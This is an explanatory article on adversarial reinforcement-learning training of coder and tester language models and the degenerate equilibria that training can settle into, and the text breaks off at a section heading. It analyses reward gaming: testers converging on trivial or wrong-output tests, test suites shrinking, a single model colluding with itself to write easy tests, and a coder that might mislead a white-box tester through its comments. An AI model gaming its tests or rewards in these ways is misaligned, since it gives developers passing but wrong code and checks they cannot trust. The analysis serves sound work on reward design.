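# Degenerate equilibria between code generators and adversarial test generators

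## How a coder and a tester train each other, and when the outcome is degenerate

Adversarial training of code and test generators is a form of reinforcement learning in which two language models determine each other's rewards. One model, the coder, writes programs, and the other, the tester, writes the tests those programs have to pass. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a problem, a procedure scores each answer with a number (the reward), and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely next time. For code, the scoring procedure is usually a fixed set of tests. In adversarial training, the tester writes the tests instead and receives its own reward based on how the coder's programs do on them, mostly for making the programs fail.

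Training a coder and a tester together is meant to make the code better and the tests harder in turn, without people having to write more tests by hand. Researchers published several working systems of this type in 2025 and 2026. But the rewards depend only on whether programs and tests agree, so the two models can score well without producing a correct program or an informative test. Training can then settle in a bad state, called a degenerate equilibrium, in which the rewards look good or have merely stopped changing.

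### Why anyone trains a model to write tests

A unit test pairs an input with the output a program must return for it, called the expected output. For a sorting function, "[2, 1] gives [1, 2]" is a unit test. A computer can run it in milliseconds and report pass or fail, so programming suits reinforcement learning better than essay writing does. But Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, that a test can fail because the program is wrong, but also because of a mistake in the test, the environment it runs in, or somebody's reading of the requirement.

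Trusted tests, which come from outside the game and are assumed correct during training, are scarce. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully curated benchmarks usually have only three to five per problem, too few to distinguish a correct program from one that works only on common inputs. Writing more is slow because a good test needs both an input that makes a subtly faulty program fail and the correct output for that input, as *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) observes. A fixed set of tests also never gets harder. Once the coder reliably passes all the tests for a problem, it learns nothing more from that problem, even if its programs still have bugs.

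Researchers disagree about whether trusted tests or correct solutions are more costly to collect. Lee and colleagues, whose system is UTRL, treat reference solutions (programs assumed correct) as plentiful and trusted tests as costly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind CURE, start from problems that come with trusted tests and call collecting correct solutions costly and labour-intensive. Each group is probably right about some datasets. All three systems still depend on one or the other. UTRL and Code-A1 need a reference solution for every training problem, and CURE needs trusted tests.

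### The training loop

The systems differ in detail, but one round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The coder writes several programs for one problem.
2. The tester writes several tests for the same problem. A black-box tester sees only the problem statement. A white-box tester also sees the coder's program and can aim at its weak spots.
3. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs the programs on the tests. The results form a pass matrix, the table showing which program passes which test.
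4. Each program earns a reward that depends on its entries in the matrix, typically the share of tests it passes. Each test earns a reward that depends on its own entries, for instance the share of programs that fail it.
5. An update shifts both models towards the answers that scored well, and the loop moves on to another problem.

CURE uses a single model in both roles. UTRL trains two models in turns, first the tester for a while, then the coder. Code-A1 updates two models in the same training step, and because its tester is white-box, each new test runs against the specific program the tester was shown. CURE also departs from step 4 by rewarding its coder only on trusted tests, so the tester's mistakes can't directly affect the coder's reward.

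### Why equal rewards teach nothing

UTRL and Code-A1 both carry out step 5 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and CURE's update has much the same form. For each problem the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

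$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Some other methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as the baseline, which saves a good deal of memory.

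The drawback is that only differences in reward within a group count. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, whether 1 or 0, each numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either add a tiny constant to it or set the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) states as a lemma that the part of the training objective that depends on reward then has zero gradient, whatever the model's parameters. If the training also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier copy of itself, only that penalty still acts on the model.

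Advantage collapse is common. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of several sizes on mathematics problems and found that the advantages collapsed completely in 28–45% of training batches. Across 245 configurations, the collapse rate early in a run explained about 62% of the variance in final accuracy, and the usual loss and accuracy curves did not reveal the problem. The answers were graded against a fixed key, so the percentages may not carry over to a coder facing a tester, but the advantages are still zero whenever all of the coder's samples in a group receive the same reward.

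A common remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe that keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch in which each problem has at least one right and one wrong answer. Adding this filter raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The filter avoids wasted updates, but it can't make an uninformative test informative. If a tester wrote only tests that every program passes, the filter would keep drawing problems and never fill a batch.

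### One problem, four tests

Take a very small problem: return the largest of 1 to 100 integers. The coder writes four programs. Two of them are program A, which is correct:

```
def largest(xs):
    return max(xs)
```

The other two are program B, which starts its running maximum at 0 and so goes wrong when every number is negative:

```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
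            best = x
    return best
```

The tester writes four tests. Test t1 has input [3] and expected output 3. Test t2 has input [-5, -2] and expected output -2. Test t3 has the empty list as input and expected output 0, although the problem promises at least one integer. Test t4 has input [1, 2] and expected output 7, which is just wrong. Program A crashes on the empty list, since Python's `max` raises an error there, while B happens to return 0. The pass matrix, with two candidate rewards for the tester alongside, looks like this:

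| Test | A | A | B | B | Share of programs that fail | Every correct program passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1: [3] gives 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 | 1 |
| t2: [-5, -2] gives -2 | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0.5 | 1 |
| t3: [] gives 0 | fail | fail | pass | pass | 0.5 | 0 |
| t4: [1, 2] gives 7 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 | 0 |

Each test represents a type. t1 is a trivial test, which is correct but which wrong programs also pass. t2 is a discriminating test, which correct programs pass and at least one wrong program fails. t3 is an out-of-constraint test, whose input the problem statement doesn't allow. t4 is a wrong-output test, whose input is allowed but whose expected output contradicts the problem statement.

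If the coder's reward is the share of tests it passes, then on t1 alone all four programs score 1 and the advantages are zero. On t2 alone, the A programs get an advantage of +1 and the B programs −1, as they should. On t3 alone, the signs swap, so the update makes the correct program less likely. On t4 alone, every program scores 0 and the advantages are zero again. When all four tests are used together, A passes t1 and t2 and B passes t1 and t3, so every program scores 0.5 and the coder learns nothing, even though t2 is a good test.

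The outcome therefore depends heavily on which tests the tester learns to write. The most obvious reward for an adversary is the share of programs that fail its test, which gives the four tests rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the four tests form one GRPO group, their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so training reinforces only the wrong-output test. The discriminating test is neither reinforced nor discouraged, and it ties with t3, a test that penalises correct code.

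The natural repair is to reward a test when every correct program passes it. That gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. It deals with t3 and t4. But the trivial test now ties with the useful one, and the trivial test is easier to write. The tie doesn't stay a tie for long, either. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities with which the tester writes t1 and t2. In the simplest model of policy-gradient training (one adjustable score per test, and a softmax that turns scores into probabilities), the ratio between them changes at the rate

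$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the tester's average reward. Whichever test is more common at the start pulls further ahead, until the average reward reaches 1 and all movement stops. Difficult inputs also carry a greater risk of a slip in the expected output, and a slip costs the tester its reward. A tester that gets 99% of easy expected outputs right and 80% of hard ones does better by staying with the easy ones.

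Both rewards are crude, and actual systems combine refined versions of them. The tester earns a validity reward for tests that the reference solution passes and a discrimination reward for tests that expose faulty programs.

The matrix rows for t2 and t3 are mirror images, each with two passes and two failures. Someone who sees only these results, and doesn't know which programs are correct, can't tell the best test from one that would train the coder to write a bug. *CoSPlay* (2026), a method in which generated programs and tests improve each other at the time of use, works from the matrix without trusted labels. To guide its repairs, it picks the test with the highest pass rate below 1, because such a test is probably right and still catches something. In the example, this rule doesn't separate t2 from t3. *CoSPlay* also tends to keep a test that every program fails, such as t4, because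 it may be right and expose a bug that all the current programs share.

### Equilibrium, good and degenerate

Game theory supplies the notion of a stable outcome. Write $\pi_C$ for the coder's behaviour (how likely it is to write each program) and $\pi_T$ for the tester's, and let $R_C$ and $R_T$ be their expected rewards. A pair $(\pi_C^*, \pi_T^*)$ is an equilibrium, in full a Nash equilibrium, if neither side gains by changing alone:

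$$R_C(\pi_C^*, \pi_T^*) \ge R_C(\pi_C, \pi_T^*) \quad\text{and}\quad R_T(\pi_C^*, \pi_T^*) \ge R_T(\pi_C^*, \pi_T)$$

for every other $\pi_C$ and $\pi_T$. Nothing in this definition mentions correct code. A degenerate equilibrium is an equilibrium in which the code is wrong or the tests are uninformative. Reward gives neither model's training a reason to move away from it.

The example already has a degenerate equilibrium. Suppose the tester gets a reward of 1 whenever the reference solution passes its test, and the coder's reward is the share of the tester's tests that its program passes. If the tester always writes t1 and the coder always writes B, both get 1, the maximum, so neither can gain by changing. B is wrong, but the rewards don't push the coder to fix it. The same game also has a good equilibrium, where the coder always writes A and the tester always writes t2. Both get 1 there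 too, so the two outcomes look the same on a plot of rewards. Which one training reaches depends on where the models start and which tests are easy to write.

Under the other naive reward, the share of programs that fail, "always write t4" is not strictly an equilibrium, because a coder could score 1 against that tester with a program that returns 7 for [1, 2]. But suppose the tester draws its expected output at random from a thousand wrong numbers. Guessing then gives the coder an expected score of at most 1/1000. A correct program scores 0, just as B does, and the tester scores 1 against either, so this useless outcome is effectively an equilibrium.

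The literature uses "equilibrium" more loosely. *Code-A1*, by Wang and colleagues, describes the two models as approaching equilibrium when the number of tests entering a store of past failures at each step converges with the number leaving it. These counts describe what the models did, but they don't rule out that either model could have earned a higher reward by acting differently.

### Three things that look similar

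Whether noisy tests are a sign of a degenerate equilibrium depends on whether the tester's reward rises as its errors become more frequent. A tester may get one expected output in ten wrong because the arithmetic is hard, and this will hurt the coder. But if such errors lower the tester's reward, training discourages them, and those that remain reflect the tester's limited skill. Some noise is also tolerable. For CURE, Wang and colleagues prove, under independence assumptions, that adding up the results of many generated tests will almost surely rank a correct program above a wrong one, provided a test is more likely to be correct and reject the wrong program than to be incorrect and accept it. In the example, both probabilities are one in four (t2 and t3), so A and B tie.

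Unfinished training can also be mistaken for an equilibrium, especially when the models train in turns. A plateau in the tester's reward during its turn shows only that the tester has adapted to a coder that isn't being updated. In the UTRL experiments of Lee and colleagues, the tester's reward levelled off within its turn, then fell sharply once the coder had trained.

The hardest case to tell apart is one where training stalls at a point that is not an equilibrium of the game. Suppose the tester always writes the excellent test t2 and the coder nearly always writes B. If a group contains only B, every program scores 0, so GRPO gives them all zero advantage and the coder doesn't change. Switching to A would raise the coder's reward from 0 to 1, so this is not an equilibrium, but the coder can't learn this from groups without A. If it writes A with probability 1%, a group of 8 samples (the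 number Code-A1 uses) contains no A about 92% of the time. With the 64 samples per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the figure drops to about 53%.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. More samples per group or a better starting model can help a coder that is merely stuck. Neither helps a coder that writes B against t1, because when it occasionally writes A, it gets the same reward as for B. One way to tell the problems apart is to add a hand-written correct program to the group. If it gets a higher reward than the others, the rewards are fine and the problem is in the sampling. If it gets the same reward or less, the tests or the rewards that led to them need to change. The same check works for the tester, using a hand-written discriminating test.

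### Four failures, and the word "valid"

Four ways of going wrong turn up again and again in these systems:

- The tester writes trivial tests, so that wrong programs earn full reward along with correct ones.
- The tester writes wrong-output tests and collects its reward because correct programs fail them.
- The tester writes out-of-constraint tests, and the coder gains or loses reward for its behaviour on inputs that it was never supposed to handle.
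- The coder learns the tester's habits and produces programs that pass the tests this tester tends to write and fail elsewhere.

Some degenerate outcomes are phases that training passes through rather than equilibria in the strict sense. Forgetting or stalled updates often accompany them.

The word "valid" can mislead readers of published descriptions of these failures. UTRL calls a test "functionally valid" when the reference solution passes it. Code-A1 calls a test valid when the function call runs on the reference solution without an error, doesn't duplicate another call in the same set, and has an expected output that matches what the reference returns. Neither definition requires the problem to permit the input. Liang and colleagues treat input validity, meaning that the input obeys the problem's constraints, as separate from the correctness of the expected output. They regard agreement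 with a reference program as a practical proxy, which assumes that the reference meets the requirement and that the test doesn't depend on the reference's incidental behaviour.

Test t3 shows why that assumption matters. If the reference solution is program A, it crashes on the empty list, and t3 counts as invalid under both definitions. But a careful programmer might have written the reference as `max(xs, default=0)`, which is equally correct for lists of 1 to 100 integers and returns 0 for an empty one. With that reference, t3 counts as valid, so program A loses reward for crashing, while program B does not lose reward despite its bug. An input validator, which checks inputs against the stated constraints, would reject the empty list with either reference.

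## Tests that every program passes

An occasional trivial test does little harm. The damage comes when the tester writes almost nothing else.

There are at least three ways training can lead to tests that every program passes. The tester's reward may depend only on whether its tests are correct. It may depend on the proportion of tests that are correct, which the tester can raise to 100% by writing only one easy test. Or a single model may write both the programs and the tests, and get more total reward by writing easy tests for its own programs. Researchers have seen short suites of trivial tests become dominant during training. There is much less evidence that a single model makes tests easy for its own programs.

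### Rewarding correctness alone

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) sets two requirements for a test suite. The reference solution should pass it, and plausible wrong programs should fail it. A validity reward alone covers only the first requirement, so the tester's reward doesn't depend on how good the coder is, and the two models no longer really compete.

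In the largest-number example, the models were at an equilibrium under this reward when the test generator always wrote t1 and the code generator always wrote B. There are many other equilibria, because both models earn their maximum reward whenever the tests are correct and the program passes them all. Some of these equilibria include excellent tests, but easy tests earn the reward more reliably.

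CURE's prompt for its tester contains the same tension. It calls for a test that can distinguish correct code from incorrect code, but it also includes advice to start from an input the model can handle reliably and to change the input if the model isn't sure of the output. That advice is sensible for avoiding wrong tests, but a reward based only on validity would reinforce the use of safe inputs and give the model no incentive to choose discriminating ones.

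### What a test adds to a ranking

To find a better reward, Wang and colleagues start from best-of-N selection, where people use generated tests to choose among programs. A model writes N programs and some tests, and the program that passes the most tests becomes the answer. For CURE, they ask how often a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one.

In their analysis, the tester writes a correct test with probability $p_u$. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability $p_{01}$ and a wrong test with probability $p_{00}$. (The first subscript refers to the program and the second to the test, with 0 for wrong and 1 for correct.) They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one.

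For one correct program, one wrong program and one generated test, let $X$ be the correct program's result minus the wrong program's result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0.

- If the test is correct, the correct program passes. $X$ is 1 when the wrong program fails, which has probability $1 - p_{01}$, and 0 otherwise.
- If the test is wrong, the correct program fails. $X$ is −1 when the wrong program passes, which has probability $p_{00}$, and 0 otherwise.

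Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives the expected value of $X$:

$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00}$$

Over $m$ tests, the correct program's lead is the sum of $m$ independent copies of $X$. As $m$ grows, the probability that the correct program is ahead tends to 1 if $\mu$ is positive and to 0 if $\mu$ is negative. When $\mu$ is positive, this probability is at least $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities.

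Suppose 80% of the tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong ones. Then $\mu = 0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. With 16 tests, the inequality guarantees only that the correct program wins at least 34.5% of the time, while the actual probability under the same assumptions is about 99.9%. Because the bound is so loose, $\mu$ is more useful for deciding what the reward should measure than for working out how many tests to write.

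If the tester writes only trivial tests, $p_u = 1$ and $p_{01} = 1$, so $\mu = 0$. If it writes only tests that every program fails, $p_u = 0$ and $p_{00} = 0$, so $\mu$ is again 0. In both cases $X$ is 0 on every test, so the two programs stay tied however many tests there are, even though the first tester is always right and the second is always wrong. The proof in the paper gives the correct program a probability of one half when $\mu = 0$, but that argument needs $X$ to vary. A tester that writes only tests like t3 from the largest-number example, which wrong programs pass and correct ones fail, does much worse, with $\mu = -1$.

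The most important assumption here is that one number, $p_{01}$, describes every wrong program. A tester can do well on average and still never expose a particular bug. Program B from the same example fails only when all the numbers are negative. If 5% of the correct tests have such inputs, $p_{01}$ for B is 95%, and with the other values unchanged, $\mu$ falls from 0.46 to 0.02. It would take about 400 tests to rank a correct program above B with 95% confidence. If the tester never writes an all-negative input, $\mu$ for B is −0.02, and adding tests makes the ranking worse.

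### CURE's reward for a single test

CURE's tester reward is an estimate of $\mu$ for each generated test, up to a constant factor. It uses the trusted tests to sort the coder's programs, counting a program as correct if it passes all of them. For a test $t$ the reward is then

$$R(t) = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail } t & \text{if every correct program passes } t\\[4pt] -\,(\text{number of wrong programs that pass } t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

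This follows the paper's text, not its printed equation. The equation multiplies over all the programs, including the wrong ones, which would always cancel its positive term.

In the running example, with two copies each of A and B, the trivial test t1 earns 0 because no wrong program fails it. The discriminating test t2 earns 2, t3 earns −2 because both copies of B pass it, and t4, which no program passes, earns 0. If these four tests form a group, their advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Training then reinforces t2 and discourages t3, which neither of the naive rewards achieved.

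The reward doesn't always discourage trivial tests. In a group with three copies of t1 and one of t3, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −2, and the trivial tests get a positive advantage of about 0.58. Early in training, when many tests are wrong, the update therefore favours easy correct tests. That may be a reasonable first step, but the tester will learn to write discriminating tests only if it sometimes writes one by chance.

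The tester also learns nothing from some batches, and possibly the wrong thing from others. If all the programs are correct, every test gets a reward of 0. If none is correct, the condition "every correct program passes" holds automatically. The formula then rewards a test for each program that fails it, so a test like t4 gets the highest reward. The paper doesn't address this case in its method section or appendix. An implementation could skip such batches, but it is unclear whether CURE's does. Batches with no correct program are probably not rare. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model solved about 26% of the held-out problems from CodeContests, which also supplied the training problems, per attempt, and its successes were presumably concentrated on the easier ones.

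Weak trusted tests cause a subtler problem. Suppose the coder also writes a program C that returns the first number in the list, and the only trusted test checks that [1, 2] gives 2. C fails it, but A and B both pass, so B counts as correct. B and C both fail t2, so t2 earns 0, no more than the trivial t1. A test that checks that [1, 5] gives 5 earns a positive reward because A and B pass and C fails. CURE's tester therefore earns reward for catching faults that the trusted tests already catch, and nothing extra for finding new ones.

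CURE rewards its coder using only trusted tests, so the harm from trivial tests comes after training, when people use the tester to choose between programs or to reward another model.

### How far CURE's tests improved

Wang and colleagues compared their full reward with a validity-only version, which is 1 if all correct programs pass the test and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each. Under the validity-only reward, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time and wrong tests 14.7%. Under the full reward, these rates were 36.5% and 9.1%.

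If 80% of the tests were correct in both runs, $\mu$ would be about 0.43 for the validity-only tester and 0.49 for the other. To make up the difference, the validity-only tester would need about 88% of its tests to be correct. The gap matters, but the validity-only tester did not collapse. Even with no reward for catching faults, it wrote correct tests that wrong programs failed more than half the time. However, the prompt still asked for discriminating tests, and 100 steps may be too few to reveal a slow drift towards easy ones.

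Test accuracy is a poor measure of this failure, because trivial tests are accurate. Replacing a test that everything fails with one that everything passes raises accuracy and leaves $\mu$ unchanged. A better measure is how much selection helps: the accuracy of the best of 16 programs, chosen with 16 generated tests, minus the accuracy of a single program. Averaging the paper's results over its five benchmarks gives the following:

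| Base model | Correct tests, before and after CURE | Gain from selection, before and after CURE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27% → 60% | 6.3 → 11.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40% → 83% | 9.4 → 11.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% → 79% | 5.6 → 5.9 points |

The 7B model's tests clearly became more useful. The 14B model's test accuracy doubled, but selection improved only a little. Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before it answers, gained 26 points in test accuracy with almost no improvement in selection.

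The Qwen3-4B result could be due to the model's programs being much better to begin with, which may have left less for the tests to sort out, or to chance, since each selection figure comes from a single run. But CURE also modifies the reward for this model to shorten its answers. For tests with an above-average reward, the modified version replaces the size of that reward with a score based on length. A test that catches ten wrong programs then gets no more reward than an equally long answer that catches two. Working out the expected output for a difficult input usually takes a longer answer, so the change could well favour easier tests, although no experiment in the paper isolates the effect.

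### Suites that shrink

CURE scores tests one at a time, but UTRL's tester writes a whole suite in one answer and receives one reward for it, so training can exploit the suite's length. If validity means the fraction of the suite that the reference solution passes, a single trivial test scores 1, while a suite of twelve ambitious tests with four of them wrong scores 0.67.

The UTRL reward has two parts. For the discrimination reward, Lee and colleagues first throw out every test that the reference solution fails. They then measure the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. If $V$ is the set of remaining tests and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of programs, the reward is

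$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}}\Big[1 - \prod_{t \in V} \text{pass}(C, t)\Big]$$

where $\text{pass}(C,t)$ is 1 if program $C$ passes test $t$ and 0 otherwise. The paper illustrates it with a suite of five tests, of which the reference passes three. Four of six programs fail at least one of those three, so the reward is 4/6, or 0.667. (The equation printed in the paper seems to contain a slip, since it would count programs that pass at least one valid test. The version here matches the illustration.)

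For a suite $T$, the validity reward is

$$R_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|V|}{\max(|T|,\, 12)}$$

and the tester's total is $\lambda R_{\text{disc}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{valid}}$, with $\lambda = 0.85$ in the main experiments. The 12 in the denominator sets a minimum count. A suite with a single trivial test now has a validity of 1/12 instead of 1.

In the running example, with program A as the reference, a suite of all four tests keeps t1 and t2. Half of the programs fail t2, so the suite earns $0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 2/12 = 0.45$. A suite with only t1 earns 0.0125, but would earn 0.15 without the minimum. The filter also protects the coder, whose reward is the share of the remaining tests that its program passes. Program A scores 1 and B scores 0.5, whereas the two tied when all four tests counted.

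The minimum count removes the advantage of stopping early, but it doesn't rule out trivial tests. Twelve of them still earn 0.15. Twelve copies of t1 would earn the same because the formula doesn't check for repeats, although the model is prompted to avoid them.

When Lee and colleagues removed the minimum and kept everything else the same, the tester collapsed to writing extremely few tests, all of them trivial, even though 85% of the reward was still for discrimination.

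A likely reason is the way GRPO normalises rewards. When the programs are all correct, or so bad that any test catches them, every suite in a group catches the same number. Subtracting the group's mean then removes the discrimination reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.15. The advantages depend on validity alone, as if $\lambda$ were 0. In such a group, one trivial test scores 1 for validity, while the twelve-test suite with four mistakes scores 0.67. With the minimum in place, the trivial test scores only 0.08.

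Code-A1 deals with the same temptation more bluntly. It scores exactly five tests per answer and counts repeated calls as invalid.

The experiments on $\lambda$ show how much the balance between the two rewards matters. Lee and colleagues trained testers with three values, where 0 removes the discrimination reward and 1 removes the validity reward. They then used each tester's suites to pick the best of 32 programs on 945 competitive programming tasks:

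| Weight on discrimination ($\lambda$) | Valid tests | Accuracy with Qwen3-4B programs | Accuracy with Qwen3-8B programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% |

The shares of valid tests fall as one would expect, and the mixed reward does best with both sets of programs. But the differences in accuracy are small. The mixed reward beats validity alone by 1.3 points (about 12 tasks) with Qwen3-4B programs and by 0.7 points (about 7 tasks) with Qwen3-8B programs. The choice of tasks alone gives each of these accuracies a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the paper reports no error bars.

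The tester also improved with no discrimination reward, rising from 9.8% before training to 13.1% when choosing among Qwen3-8B programs. So a validity-only reward, at least with a minimum count, did not make the tester worse here. Much of the early benefit may come from getting more expected outputs right.

But the runs were probably short. The accuracies for $\lambda = 0.85$ are identical to those the paper gives for the end of the tester's first round of training, which lasted 50 steps. Wang and colleagues report that in Code-A1, where training ran for 111 steps, a tester rewarded only for validity did converge on trivial tests.

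Lee and colleagues also compared UTRL with CURE, using the same base model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and the same number of training problems from the same collection. When tests were used to select among 32 Qwen3-8B programs, accuracy was 9.7% with CURE's tests, 14.1% with UTRL's and 21.0% with the benchmark's trusted tests. One plausible reason for CURE's lower score is that its 16 tests are sampled separately, so they may all repeat the same easy idea. UTRL's tester has its earlier tests in context as it writes each new one, and its reward rises when a new test catches a program that the earlier ones missed. The prompts also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

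Liang and colleagues recommend freezing a tester of this kind and then evaluating it on new tasks, with faulty programs from other sources and model families. This comparison largely meets that standard. With programs from GPT-4o, which belongs to a different model family, UTRL still led 16.0% to 13.8%.

### One model in both roles

A separate tester whose reward depends on exposing faults loses part of that reward if it goes easy on the coder. The incentive may be different when one model does both jobs. In the Code-A1 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a white-box tester that shares the coder's weights will write trivial tests, because the reward the model gets when its code passes offsets the penalty for weak testing. They call this self-collusion, and it is their main reason for training two separate models.

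A little arithmetic shows what the argument requires. Let $p$ be the share of tests that the program passes and $v$ the share of tests that are valid. The coder earns $p$. In the simplest case, Code-A1's tester earns the average of $v$ and $1-p$. The two rewards add up to

$$p + \frac{v + (1-p)}{2} = \frac{1 + v + p}{2}$$

which rises with $p$. Valid tests that the program passes bring in 1.5 altogether, while valid tests that it fails bring in only 1. A model trained to maximise this sum would do best to write tests that its own programs pass.

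But sharing weights doesn't by itself mean that training maximises the sum. GRPO compares sets of tests with one another using only the tester's reward. Against program B, the tester gets 0.5 for the trivial test and 1 for the discriminating test, so the update favours the discriminating test even if the same model wrote B. The model would collude only if an implementation pooled the two rewards, or if habits it learned in one role carried over to the other. CURE, which also uses a single model, normalises the two rewards separately, and its coder gains nothing from weak tests.

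It is also unclear why collusion should depend on white-box access. A black-box tester can write trivial tests too, and the sum above would reward it equally. Seeing the program does let the tester avoid triggering a particular bug, for instance by including a positive number in every test of B.

White-box access also lets the coder influence the tests when the two models are separate, because the tester reads the coder's program before writing them. A misleading comment or variable name that led the tester to write weaker tests would raise the coder's reward. A separate tester loses reward when this works, so training should make it harder to fool, but the claim that two models eliminate the risk still seems too strong. Wang and colleagues don't report any programs that mislead the tester in this way.

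Nor do they report a run in which one model played both roles with white-box access. They cite earlier work on reward tampering in support of the argument, but their own self-play baseline shows the tester only the problem statement, precisely to prevent collusion. Collusion therefore remains a hypothesis as far as these experiments go. What they do compare is black-box self-play with Code-A1's two models and white-box tester, along with ordinary training on trusted tests. The figures are average accuracies over three code generation benchmarks:

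| Size of model | One model, black-box | Code-A1 | Trusted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.88 | 56.95 | 56.23 |
| 3B | 64.67 | 66.15 | 65.14 |
| 7B | 70.39 | 70.72 | 70.37 |

Code-A1 leads at every model size, by about 1 to 1.5 points for the smaller models and by 0.33 at 7B, where all three methods nearly tie. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell whether the 7B difference is just noise.

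The comparison also changes two things at once, since Code-A1 uses separate models and lets the tester see the code. An ablation at 1.5B helps separate their effects. With two models and a black-box tester, the average was 55.00, slightly below the single model's 55.88. Letting the separate tester see the program raised it to 56.95. Using separate models did not help by itself here, and access to the code seems to account for the improvement.

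One of the paper's examples shows the effect of that access. The problem is to find every distinct triple of numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The coder's program found the triples but could return the same one twice, yet it passed both the human-written tests and the tests that the tester wrote before training. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], where the triple (-2, 1, 1) can be formed in several ways, and the program failed on them.

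The black-box single model doesn't seem to have drifted into trivial tests either. Wang and colleagues measured mutation scores, the share of deliberately altered programs that a set of tests catches. With five tests, the self-play tester scored higher than Code-A1's at all three sizes: 28.9 against 26.4 at 1.5B, 50.9 against 49.6 at 3B and 55.6 against 53.1 at 7B. Code-A1's tester, however, wrote more tests with the correct expected output at every size.

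## Tests that demand a wrong output

A tester that earns reward only when programs fail does best with tests like t4 in the largest-number example, which gives 7 as the correct output for [1, 2]. The tester can write such a test without knowing the coder's bugs, and while knowing almost nothing about the problem, because almost any wrong number will do. Once the tester writes nothing else, the coder's rewards are all equal and so are the tester's, so neither model changes.

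One wrong-output test among several good ones does less harm when the coder's reward is the share of tests it passes than when the reward is all-or-nothing. If every program fails the test, adding it to a suite of $n$ tests multiplies every program's share by $n/(n+1)$. The mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so GRPO's advantages stay the same. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the same test gives every program 0, so the coder learns nothing from the other tests.

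A wrong-output test does more harm when a faulty program passes it. Suppose a test expects 0 for [-5, -2]. Program B returns 0 and program A doesn't, so the update makes B's bug more common. A tester rewarded only for failures would do better with t4, which B also fails, so this test is more likely to come from a tester that makes the same mistake as the coder.

### Unsolvable mazes

Researchers who train agents in generated environments met the same problem years earlier. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), one model, the designer, lays out mazes in which another model, the agent, has to find a goal. If the designer's reward is the negative of the agent's score, the designer does best by walling off the goal. The agent then fails whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. Agents trained this way solved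 mazes about as complex as those solved by agents trained on randomly placed walls, and using populations of designers and agents didn't help.

Dennis and colleagues show the collapse more directly in an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, in which the adversary pushed on the robot's joints. They initially capped the adversary's strength at 10% of the robot's own and raised the cap to 100% over 300 iterations. Once the adversary had its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

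Their remedy, called PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the original agent, the protagonist. The designer's reward is the difference between their scores, which approximates the protagonist's regret (how much better it could have done):

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

The designer earns reward only for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, so it earns nothing for an unsolvable maze, where both score 0. If faster solutions score higher, the largest regret comes from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the difficulty should rise gradually.

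Dennis and colleagues also prove that if the three models reach a Nash equilibrium, and the designer and antagonist couldn't do better even by changing their strategies together, then the protagonist's behaviour minimises its worst-case regret. They don't prove that training reaches such an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that training several models together may not converge.

On a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the purely adversarial designer and 0% for those trained on random mazes. On another hand-designed maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents in none.

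### The reference solution as antagonist

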